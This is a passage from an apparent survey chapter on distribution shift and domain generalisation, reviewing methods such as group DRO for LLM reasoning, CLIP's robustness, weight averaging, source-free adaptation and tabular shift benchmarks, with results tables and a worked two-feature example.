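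Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined GRPO with group DRO. They sort problems into bins by an estimate of how often at least one of the model's eight current answers is correct, and move a problem to another bin when this rate changes enough. They tested two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's recent average loss, much like the group weights of Sagawa and colleagues. Rollout-GDRO samples more answers for some bins and fewer for others, while keeping the average at four per problem. In their analysis, the ideal number of answers grows with the square root of the variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many answers.

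Three sizes of the Qwen3 language model were trained on about 14,000 mathematical problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods gained about five to seven points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat too high.

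These experiments provide little evidence about robustness to shift. Five of the six test sets contain mathematical or quantitative problems. The sixth, GPQA, contains difficult science questions, and Prompt-GDRO raised the average accuracy of single answers on it by 1.6 to 5.3 points, which suggests some transfer to other subjects. Almost all the results are averages, and Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small additional study on a mathematics benchmark, where it rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%.

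The difficulty bins are also less useful for a guarantee than the groups in Waterbirds, because the problems in each bin change as the model improves, whereas a group such as waterbirds on land contains the same images throughout training. A low loss in every bin would protect against a change in the mix of those problems, but not against new kinds of problems.

The gains could also come from more efficient training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the size of the training update for a problem depends on how much its sampled answers vary in correctness. When a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half are correct, 0.22 when 95% are, and zero when all or none are. Shifting effort from nearly solved problems to those the model solves about half the time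 therefore gives larger updates, even if the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

Weighting cannot help with problems for which every sampled answer is wrong, because their advantages are zero at any weight. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from hard problems when training small language models with GRPO. Researchers could test whether group DRO makes these models more robust to shift by fixing the groups before training, for example by subject, and then measuring accuracy on each training subject and on subjects left out of training.

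## Does large-scale pretraining make the three approaches unnecessary?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that no method clearly beat ERM, started their networks from weights trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Researchers now often start from models pretrained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. On many benchmarks, this has raised accuracy under shift by more than any of the three approaches did. As with ImageNet, though, a domain that is absent from the labelled training data may be common in the pretraining data.

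### CLIP under shift

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions. One network, $g$, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, $t$, does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar for a picture and another picture's caption. The model can then classify images without any labelled examples. The user writes a caption $s_j$ for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

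$$\hat y=\arg\max_j\ \langle g(x),t(s_j)\rangle.$$

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, report that a large CLIP model correctly classified 76.6% of ImageNet's test images zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Its accuracy averaged 73.4% over five shifted versions of the test: newly collected photographs, objects in unusual scenes, artworks and other renditions, sketches, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

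To judge such results, researchers use effective robustness, which is the height of a model above the line that links in-distribution and OOD accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta(A_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

Here $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that models trained only on the source usually have at the same in-distribution accuracy. According to Wortsman and co-authors, zero-shot CLIP was the first method with substantial effective robustness on all of these shifts.

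In 2022, Fang and co-authors traced CLIP's robustness to distribution shift to the distribution of its training images. They found that the number of images, the captions and the training objective mattered little, but did not identify which property of the distribution was responsible. Varied photographs might have taught CLIP better features, or its training data might have contained many sketches and paintings. A 2023 study removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but other drawings in the same styles could have remained.

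### Removing a visual style from the pretraining data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove whole styles. They started with about 200 million captioned web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural (fine texture), rendition (flat or simplified texture, as in sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the confidence threshold to give 98% precision for each style on the validation images. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. With the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 study's filtered data were still renditions.

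They then trained CLIP models from scratch. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, then tested the models on five sets of natural images and seven of renditions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for models trained on 57 million images each.

| Pretraining images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
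| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. Putting renditions back removed the gap, so the missing style probably caused it, rather than some other effect of the filter. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales, but they did not have enough clean data to test this with the roughly 400 million images used to train the original CLIP.

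The models still generalised between styles to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for tests with hundreds of classes, although a few stray renditions in the "natural" data may have raised it slightly. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Web-scale pretraining works partly by widening the training distribution until it overlaps with the target. This helps with classifying sketches, but CLIP's accuracy on sketches is weak evidence of how well it would classify hospital slides with a stain that rarely appears on the web.

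### Images that pretraining did not cover well

Pretraining on similar images may not be enough if the model has not learned to connect them with the right word. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured this connection as the cosine similarity between CLIP's representation of an image and its representation of a caption that names the correct class. This alignment score, computed before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a large web dataset did.

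They then split the target images of five DomainBed datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned ones at a score of 0.21. They left out images with very low scores, many of which were mislabelled, and a few with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. MPA averages a network's weights during training. CLIPood averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models and also uses CLIP's text network in training.

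| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training with target labels | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The results of Teterwak and colleagues support a milder conclusion than their own, which is that current methods mainly exploit what pretraining provides and learn few new features that generalise. CLIPood beats ERM by 13.6 points on well-aligned images and still by 10.1 points on poorly aligned ones. On the poorly aligned images, it scores 18.7 points lower than a model trained with target labels, but about two thirds of that gap comes from the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scored 19.9% and the other model 83.2%. The gap averages less than eight points on the other four datasets.

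CLIP fine-tuned with ERM did worse than CLIP without further training, so fine-tuning must have damaged something useful. Part of the damage may come from unsuitable settings, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of retuning them. MPA and CLIPood both limit such damage by averaging weights, and neither relies on comparing the training domains with each other. CORAL, which does compare them, scored slightly below ERM.

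Research on street scenes also suggests that the starting model matters more than the method. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods that learn from computer-generated images to label every pixel of a real photograph. The usual score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. The best method using one standard network pretrained on ImageNet scores 48.0%, only 0.9 points more than a method from early 2023. The best score with large models pretrained on web-scale data is 68.3%, but these models also have larger and newer architectures, so the extra pretraining data can't explain the whole improvement.

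### Why fine-tuning can reduce accuracy under shift

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain the damage from fine-tuning with a linear model, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where the matrix $B$ computes the pretrained features and $v$ is a new last layer. Linear probing trains only $v$, while full fine-tuning trains both. Each full fine-tuning step changes $B$ only in directions that occur in the training inputs, but the change in $v$ affects every input.

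For example, suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, the pretrained feature is exactly $x_1+x_2$, and $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. The last layer is a single weight that starts at zero. Linear probing raises it to 1, which gives the true rule. Fine-tuning in small steps raises both the last-layer weight and the feature's weight on $x_1$ until their product is 1, with the first at about 0.79 and the second at about 1.27. The feature's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, so the final model predicts $x_1+0.79\,x_2$. It fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

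For models of this kind with perfect pretrained features, Kumar and colleagues prove under mild conditions that fine-tuning from a random last layer has a positive OOD error at every point in training, so early stopping cannot eliminate the error. If the last layer starts at the linear probing solution, the error is zero throughout. They therefore recommend linear probing before full fine-tuning, so that the last layer is already close to correct when the features begin to change.

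They tested this on ten shifts, using networks pretrained in several ways:

| Training | In-distribution accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy than linear probing on only two shifts, both with test sets that researchers had designed to resemble the original closely. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to choose the learning rate and stopping point, linear probing was more accurate, at 67.1% compared with 61.3% for full fine-tuning. Like the retrained last layers in the Waterbirds experiments, linear probing depends on good pretrained features.

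### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues protect CLIP's robustness after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Fine-tuning the large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on the five shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifts, better on both measures than CLIP before or after fine-tuning. Using this value of $\alpha$ requires no target labels, and the averaged model takes no longer to run than either model alone because it is a single set of weights.

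Averaging works here even though averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network no better than guessing. The fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The zero-shot model was more confident on most of the shifted test sets, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow each model on the cases where it was more accurate.

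Averaging also reduces the problem of choosing settings without target labels. In one comparison, two learning rates gave accuracies only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to eight points apart under shift. Validation on source data would hardly have distinguished them.

### Many partial networks in one training run

*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) introduces GMixout, a method that approximates an average of many networks in a single training run. GMixout trains a random tenth of the weights for a number of steps while holding the rest at reference values. It then moves the reference values halfway towards the new weights and repeats the process with a new random tenth each time until training ends.

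The reasoning comes from a formula for the expected error of an average of $M$ networks:

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance},$$

plus a term that grows with the distance between the networks' weights. Averaging removes most of the variance but leaves the covariance, which reflects mistakes the networks have in common. Training each random selection for longer lets the partial networks become more different. In a test on DomainNet, with sketches as the source, GMixout reached 75.3% on the other styles, compared with 68.3% for a version that trained all the weights but updated the reference in the same way.

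The next table gives results under distribution shift. The wildlife score is macro-F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Model soups average the weights of five separately fine-tuned networks.

| Method | DomainNet, new styles (accuracy, %) | Wildlife, new cameras (macro-F1) | ImageNet, four shifts (accuracy, %) |
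|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.1 | 12.7 | 59.1 |
| Linear probing | 62.4 | 24.7 | 56.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 | 56.5 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 60.0 | 31.8 | – |
| Model soups | 65.0 | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 35.9 | 59.9 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 | 60.7 |

The right amount of fine-tuning depends on how well the pretrained model already performs on the task. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by almost nine points on DomainNet, but it nearly tripled the score on the wildlife photographs, where zero-shot CLIP is poor and linear probing limited performance. GMixout did best in all three tests, but its lead over the strongest alternative was only 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

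Linear probing before fine-tuning did not help here, although it did in the study by Kumar and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and versions of the data, so the ranking of the methods on one model may not hold for another.

### Testing on 33 datasets

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, which they ranked by distance from ImageNet rather than from the pretraining data. Half of the score measures how unusual a dataset's images are by the standard of a model calibrated on ImageNet. The other half is the probability that the model assigns to the dataset's class names when ImageNet's are also available.

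The methods performed about equally well on datasets close to ImageNet but differed on more distant ones. On the most distant, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP. Methods that trained only a few parameters did best there, beating zero-shot CLIP by about 1% to 2%. DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because making all domains look alike removed useful features that CLIP had learned in pretraining.

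These results may reflect new classes more than new visual styles. Performance after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.76 with the combined distance score, −0.61 with the score for class names alone and only −0.10 with the score for images alone. But in most domain generalisation problems, the classes stay the same.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a domain. They trained it until a discriminator could hardly distinguish its features for DomainNet images from those for random noise, while also training CLIP on 595,000 ordinary captioned images. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.0% on DomainNet's clip art and from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet. The model had not completely forgotten DomainNet and had lost some general ability, so it only roughly approximates a model never trained on the domain.

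This weakened model averaged 45.5% accuracy over the 33 datasets with zero-shot classification, 43.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.5% after DANN. A new method, CLIP-DCA, reached 48.6%. It trains the model to recognise 512 artificial styles and the final classifier to ignore them. Adding the captioned images to ordinary fine-tuning did about as well, at 49.0%, and combining them with CLIP-DCA gave 52.1%.

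### Adapting without the source data

Privacy rules or storage limits may prevent a model's owner from sharing its training data. Source-free adaptation is still possible in such cases, because it needs only the trained source model and unlabelled target data. It often relies on self-training, in which the model learns from its own predictions on the target data. A pretrained model such as CLIP can add a second set of predictions.

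Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, combine the two separately for each image. Let $p_s$ and $p_v$ be the class probabilities from the source model and CLIP, and $K$ the number of classes. Each model gets a weight proportional to $\ln K-H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy of its prediction, and the combined probability of class $k$ is

$$q_k\ \propto\ p_{s,k}^{\,w_s}\;p_{v,k}^{\,w_v},\qquad w_s+w_v=1.$$

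Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the source model gives the first class a probability of 60% and CLIP gives it 10%. CLIP is much more confident, so its weight is about 0.95 and the combined probability is about 11%. Both models then learn from the combined prediction, which COSMO recomputes as the models change. To limit drift, COSMO keeps the more confident combined predictions closer to their initial values.

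The table gives target accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks.

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet, 126 classes | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.3 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Best source-free adaptation without CLIP | 73.5 | 68.1 | 88.0 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.1 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
| COSMO | 86.4 | 85.1 | 91.4 |

On the first two benchmarks, zero-shot CLIP, which used no source labels or adaptation, outperformed the best source-free method that did not use CLIP. Adaptation still helped, since COSMO improved on zero-shot CLIP by about four to seven points. But all three benchmarks consist of images of everyday objects, which are common on the web, so we cannot infer from them whether CLIP would be as useful for tumour slides.

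Training a model to copy CLIP can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Li and colleagues examined the Office-Home images that only the source model had initially classified correctly. After training to copy CLIP directly, the model classified 42.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% after COSMO. But COSMO's weights depend on confidence rather than correctness, so a confident mistake by CLIP could still outweigh a less confident right answer from the source model.

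### Language models and reward models

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested GMixout on text by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments without using demographic labels in training. Worst-group accuracy was 63.6% with full fine-tuning, 58.5% with LoRA and 69.0% with GMixout. LoRA had protected image models fairly well, but here it did worse than full fine-tuning. GMixout came close to the 69.9% that group DRO reached with group labels in tests by Idrissi and colleagues, but the two studies trained their models differently.

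Results from one small model and one dataset are weak evidence about current language models. *RLSbench* found no advantage from adaptation on text, and the group DRO experiments on mathematical reasoning hardly tested robustness to shift.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are used under distribution shift by design. They are trained on people's comparisons of answers from one version of the language model. Training then changes the language model, so its new answers may be unlike any that people compared. If people would judge the new answers by the same standards, this is covariate shift, and the overlap between the new answers and the compared ones can shrink as training continues. A change in the people or their standards would cause posterior drift.

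The BERT and mathematics experiments do not measure the accuracy of reward models, so they do not show whether any of the three approaches would improve it. To test this directly, researchers could collect new human judgements of answers from the changed language model. They could then use those judgements to compare reward models trained with ERM, domain adaptation, domain generalisation (with several groups of raters as domains) and DRO.

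## Which approach works on which shift, and how can one choose?

Each approach assumes that something stays the same between source and target, and can fail badly when that assumption is wrong. A small invented example illustrates this, since we can work out exactly what every method would do.

### One example for every method

Half the examples have label 1 and half have label 0. Each example has two features, C and S, which are either 1 or 0. C matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. S matches it 90% of the time in the first training domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the target. For a given label, C and S are independent. These proportions come from Colored MNIST, with C as the shape and S as the colour. The two training domains are equally large, so S matches the label 85% of the time in the pooled data. The table shows the result with unlimited data.

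| Method | Prediction it learns | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | S | 10% |
| Covariate-shift weighting | S | 10% |
| Feature alignment | S | 10% |
| Label-shift correction | S | 10% |
| Self-training | S | 10% |
| Group DRO over the two training domains | S | 10% |
| DRO over a KL ball of radius 1.40 | S | 10% |
| Invariant predictor | C | 75% |
| Group DRO over four groups (label by S) | C | 75% |
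| Adaptation that assumes C is stable | The opposite of S | 90% |
| Adaptation that assumes S is stable | S | 10% |

**ERM and weighting.** The two features disagree in 32.5% of the pooled training examples. In those cases, the probability that S is right is

$$\frac{0.85\times0.25}{0.85\times0.25+0.15\times0.75}\approx0.65,$$

so ERM follows S. In the target, the features disagree 70% of the time. Covariate-shift weighting therefore more than doubles the weight of such examples, but S is still right in 65% of them, so the weighted model follows S too.

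**Other forms of adaptation.** S equals 1 half the time in every domain, so it is already perfectly aligned, as is C. An alignment method therefore uses S, because it gives a lower source error. A label-shift correction changes nothing, because the classifier assigns label 1 to half the target, as it did in the source. Self-training uses the S-based predictions as labels, although 90% of them are wrong.

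**DRO.** A rule that follows S has an error of 20% in its worse training domain, while a rule that follows C has an error of 25% in both. Group DRO over the training domains therefore selects the rule that follows S. The target lies outside its ambiguity set, because S is right 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture of the training domains.

A larger set does not solve the problem. The KL divergence of the target from the pooled data is

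$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.85}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.15}\approx1.40,$$

so a ball of radius 1.40 just contains the target. Within this ball, the error of the S rule can rise to about 0.90. But the error of the C rule can reach 1.00, because a distribution in which C is always wrong has a divergence of only $\ln4\approx1.39$. Robust training still prefers S, as the theorem by Hu and colleagues implies.

**Methods that use C.** The relation between C and the label is the same in both training domains, so an ideal invariant predictor uses C alone. IRM is designed to find this predictor but may not succeed. Group DRO also uses C if its groups are the four combinations of label and S, because the S rule is always wrong in two of these groups, while the C rule has an error of 25% in each. The target is a mixture of the same four groups, so group DRO's worst-group guarantee covers it. However, someone must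 suspect S in advance to define the groups.

**Adaptation with the right assumption.** Let $p$ be the unknown probability that S matches the label in the target. If C is still right 75% of the time, the two features agree with probability

$$0.75p+0.25(1-p)=0.25+0.5p.$$

In the target's unlabelled data they agree 30% of the time, so $p=0.10$. The learner can now predict the opposite of S and be right 90% of the time.

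**Adaptation with the wrong assumption.** Suppose the learner instead assumes that S is still right 85% of the time. If $q$ is the reliability of C, then $0.15+0.7q=0.30$, so $q\approx0.21$. The learner infers that C has become misleading and continues to follow S. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, which is the difficulty behind the impossibility theorems.

C was equally reliable in both labelled training domains, while the reliability of S differed, which suggests that C will be as reliable in the target domain. Combining this information with the unlabelled target data gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for an invariant predictor that has no target data. But a feature's reliability may still change in a third domain even if it was the same in the first two.

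### Splitting a loss into its causes

If a few target labels are available, we can check which kind of shift caused a loss of accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the model's losses on inputs that are common in both domains. Let $L_{\text{src}}(x)$ and $L_{\text{tgt}}(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ with the source's labels and the target's labels. The "shared" distribution gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both domains:

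$$p_{\text{sh}}(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p_{\text{src}}(x)\,p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)+p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}.$$

The increase in risk is then the sum of three terms:

$$\big(\mathbb E_{\text{sh}}[L_{\text{src}}]-\mathbb E_{\text{src}}[L_{\text{src}}]\big)+\mathbb E_{\text{sh}}[L_{\text{tgt}}-L_{\text{src}}]+\big(\mathbb E_{\text{tgt}}[L_{\text{tgt}}]-\mathbb E_{\text{sh}}[L_{\text{tgt}}]\big).$$

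The first term is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, and reweighting may correct this. The second measures posterior drift. If it is large, adding a missing feature or training on target labels may help. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source, and fixing this requires labelling examples of them.

Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, they weight every source example by the predicted probability that it came from the target, and every target example by the predicted probability that it came from the source. The method needs enough target labels to measure the model's error, usually far fewer than training a new model would need.

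In the two-feature example, ERM loses 75 points of accuracy between the pooled source and the target. Posterior drift, the second term, accounts for 65.5 of those points, and the first and third terms account for 5.6 and 3.9.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by predicting whether people were employed. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the causes. The table shows the results when they chose a remedy based on the largest term.

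| Training data | Target | Remedy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Add education as a feature | 61% | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | General population | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | General population | Reweight the training data | 69% | 80% |

The second and third cases have almost the same cause but need different remedies, because reweighting can correct for having too few older people in the data but not for having none.

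The same method can explain why adaptation fails. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite images, using a network's learned features in place of the raw input. DANN lost less accuracy than ERM to the change in the features' distribution, but much more to the change in the relation between features and labels. Overall, DANN was no more accurate than ERM on the target. Zhao and colleagues had warned of this trade-off on theoretical grounds.

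A change in class frequencies also alters $P(y\mid x)$, so this split can count label shift as posterior drift. Cai and colleagues suggest separating the two by repeating the calculation with the label in place of the input. The split also becomes unreliable when the domains barely overlap, because the middle term is then estimated from only a few examples.

### Tabular data often contain posterior drift

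Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to tabular data (records with named columns). They examined 169 pairs of source and target domains with a loss of more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, posterior drift caused more than half the loss. They suspect that the tables lack variables that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect strong posterior drift to be less common in image data.

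Their benchmark, WhyShift, compares 22 methods on seven selected pairs, with 200 configurations of each method. The last column of the table shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy across all these models, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Prediction task | Source and target | Loss (points) | Share due to posterior drift | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
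| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
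| Length of taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the two cases with little posterior drift and less well in the other five. However, the share of drift does not determine how well it predicts, since the prediction was better for the taxi data, which have the most drift, than for the accident data.

No method ranked highest on every target. Tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees, were competitive on six of the seven targets, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods. DRO did well on three targets and poorly on the rest. When Liu and colleagues applied methods that rebalance the training data to XGBoost, a tree ensemble, the results did not clearly improve.

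Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including hospital readmission, loan repayment and voting. Source accuracy correlated with target accuracy at 0.81. The loss of accuracy from source to target correlated with the change in class frequencies at 0.71, but had no clear relation to posterior drift.

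Much of this disagreement may come from how the two groups measured accuracy and shift. Gardner and colleagues plotted all 15 tasks together. Easy tasks give high accuracy in both domains and hard tasks give low accuracy in both, which produces a correlation even if source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy within each task. Liu and colleagues fitted each pair separately. Their split can also count a change in class frequencies as posterior drift, so both groups may have detected the same changes but named them differently.

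No method in TableShift consistently did better than tuned tree ensembles. Robust methods tended to reduce the gap between source and target accuracy by lowering source accuracy rather than raising target accuracy. A smaller gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a method. A model with 78% source accuracy and 74% target accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 85% and 75%, but it is worse in both domains.

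Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy in both domains. Gardner and colleagues gave these methods no unlabelled target data from which to estimate the new class frequencies, so the result does not count against the confusion-matrix correction.

Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, found a similar pattern when predicting numbers instead of classes. None of nine alternatives beat ERM by a significant margin on three datasets about weather and ships' power use. Validation on a shifted domain did not reliably identify the best model either. On the real ship data, a version of ERM that compresses its features had the lowest validation error, 610 kilowatts compared with 628 for ordinary ERM. Its test error was higher than ordinary ERM's, at 1,653 kilowatts compared with 1,576, although ordinary ERM's result varied by 133 kilowatts between runs.

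Causal methods have not done better on such data. Nastl and Hardt conclude that their tabular datasets probably violate the assumptions of causal theory, and that supporters of causal methods need to produce real datasets on which the methods work.

Adding a missing variable can help much more than changing the algorithm. Liu and colleagues compared income models trained on data from California and Puerto Rico to find the kinds of people for whom their predictions differed most. A small decision tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, the researchers added a census column on English proficiency. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and hardly changed in California. The gap between the two fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. The same column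 brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a feature that explains one shift may be irrelevant to another.

### The best method for images depends on the shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. It created three kinds of shift by controlling which combinations of attributes, such as shape and colour, appeared in training.

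When an attribute was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, learned augmentation was the most consistent method. It used CycleGAN, a network that can change one attribute of an image and leave the rest alone. If most hearts in the training data are red, it can produce blue hearts to break the correlation. This requires attribute labels for the training images.

When some attribute values were rare in training but common in testing, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent approach. When the values never occurred in training, pretraining and standard augmentation did best overall. Domain generalisation methods, DANN in particular, sometimes helped but were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

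Results vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did better than pretraining. Wiles and colleagues also found that random colour changes reduced accuracy on these images, but augmentation that included such changes helped in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. The studies used different training procedures, and the strength of the colour changes may matter. Even an augmentation with a good scientific rationale therefore needs testing on images from a held-out hospital.

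The choice of label can also change the result. On one set of simple drawings, every method recognised colours perfectly on new shapes, but not shapes in new colours. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the best method from the dataset alone.

### Combining DRO with unlabelled target data

Some methods combine two of the approaches. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build DRO's ambiguity set around the target's unlabelled inputs instead of the source data. Their method also works with a single source domain, which they split as follows:

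1. They train a network on the source and keep its features.
2. They draw ten random subsets of the source, each a fifth of its size, and train a simple classifier on each.
3. They assume that the target's label probabilities are an unknown mixture of the ten classifiers' predictions.
4. They let the features of each target input move by a small distance, in case the few available inputs are not representative.
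5. They train the final classifier for the worst mixture and the worst movements.

With $\hat p_k(y\mid x)$ as the prediction of the $k$th classifier, the set of possible label probabilities is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\beta_k\,\hat p_k(y\mid x),\qquad \beta_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\beta_k=1,$$

with a limit on how far the weights $\beta_k$ may be from equal. Training alternates between moving the features to raise the loss, giving more weight to classifiers whose predictions produce a high loss, and updating the final classifier.

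The first test of the method was digit recognition with only ten unlabelled target images per class. SVHN contains house numbers, MNIST handwritten digits and USPS digits from envelopes. The hybrid in the table trains its ten classifiers with STAR, an existing adaptation method. All figures are target accuracies in per cent.

| Method | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
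| ERM | 59.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| DANN | 61.2 | 74.3 | 51.1 |
| Best of seven existing adaptation methods | 66.8 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Hybrid, tuned with target labels | 91.3 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Hybrid, tuned without target labels | 85.1 | 90.5 | 87.6 |

The hybrid did better without target labels for tuning than all the existing methods did with them. Its lead ranged from less than one point to 18 points. One favourable condition was that the target samples contained the same number of images of each digit.

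The labels used for tuning were a sizeable advantage. Kim and colleagues chose the settings using ten labelled target images per class, as many as the unlabelled images available for training. Someone who had those labels could also train on them.

The second set of tests used datasets with spurious correlations. The source contained three of the four groups in each dataset, and the target was the fourth. The table again gives target accuracy in per cent.

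| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Hybrid, tuned with target labels | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Hybrid, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO with labelled target data | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

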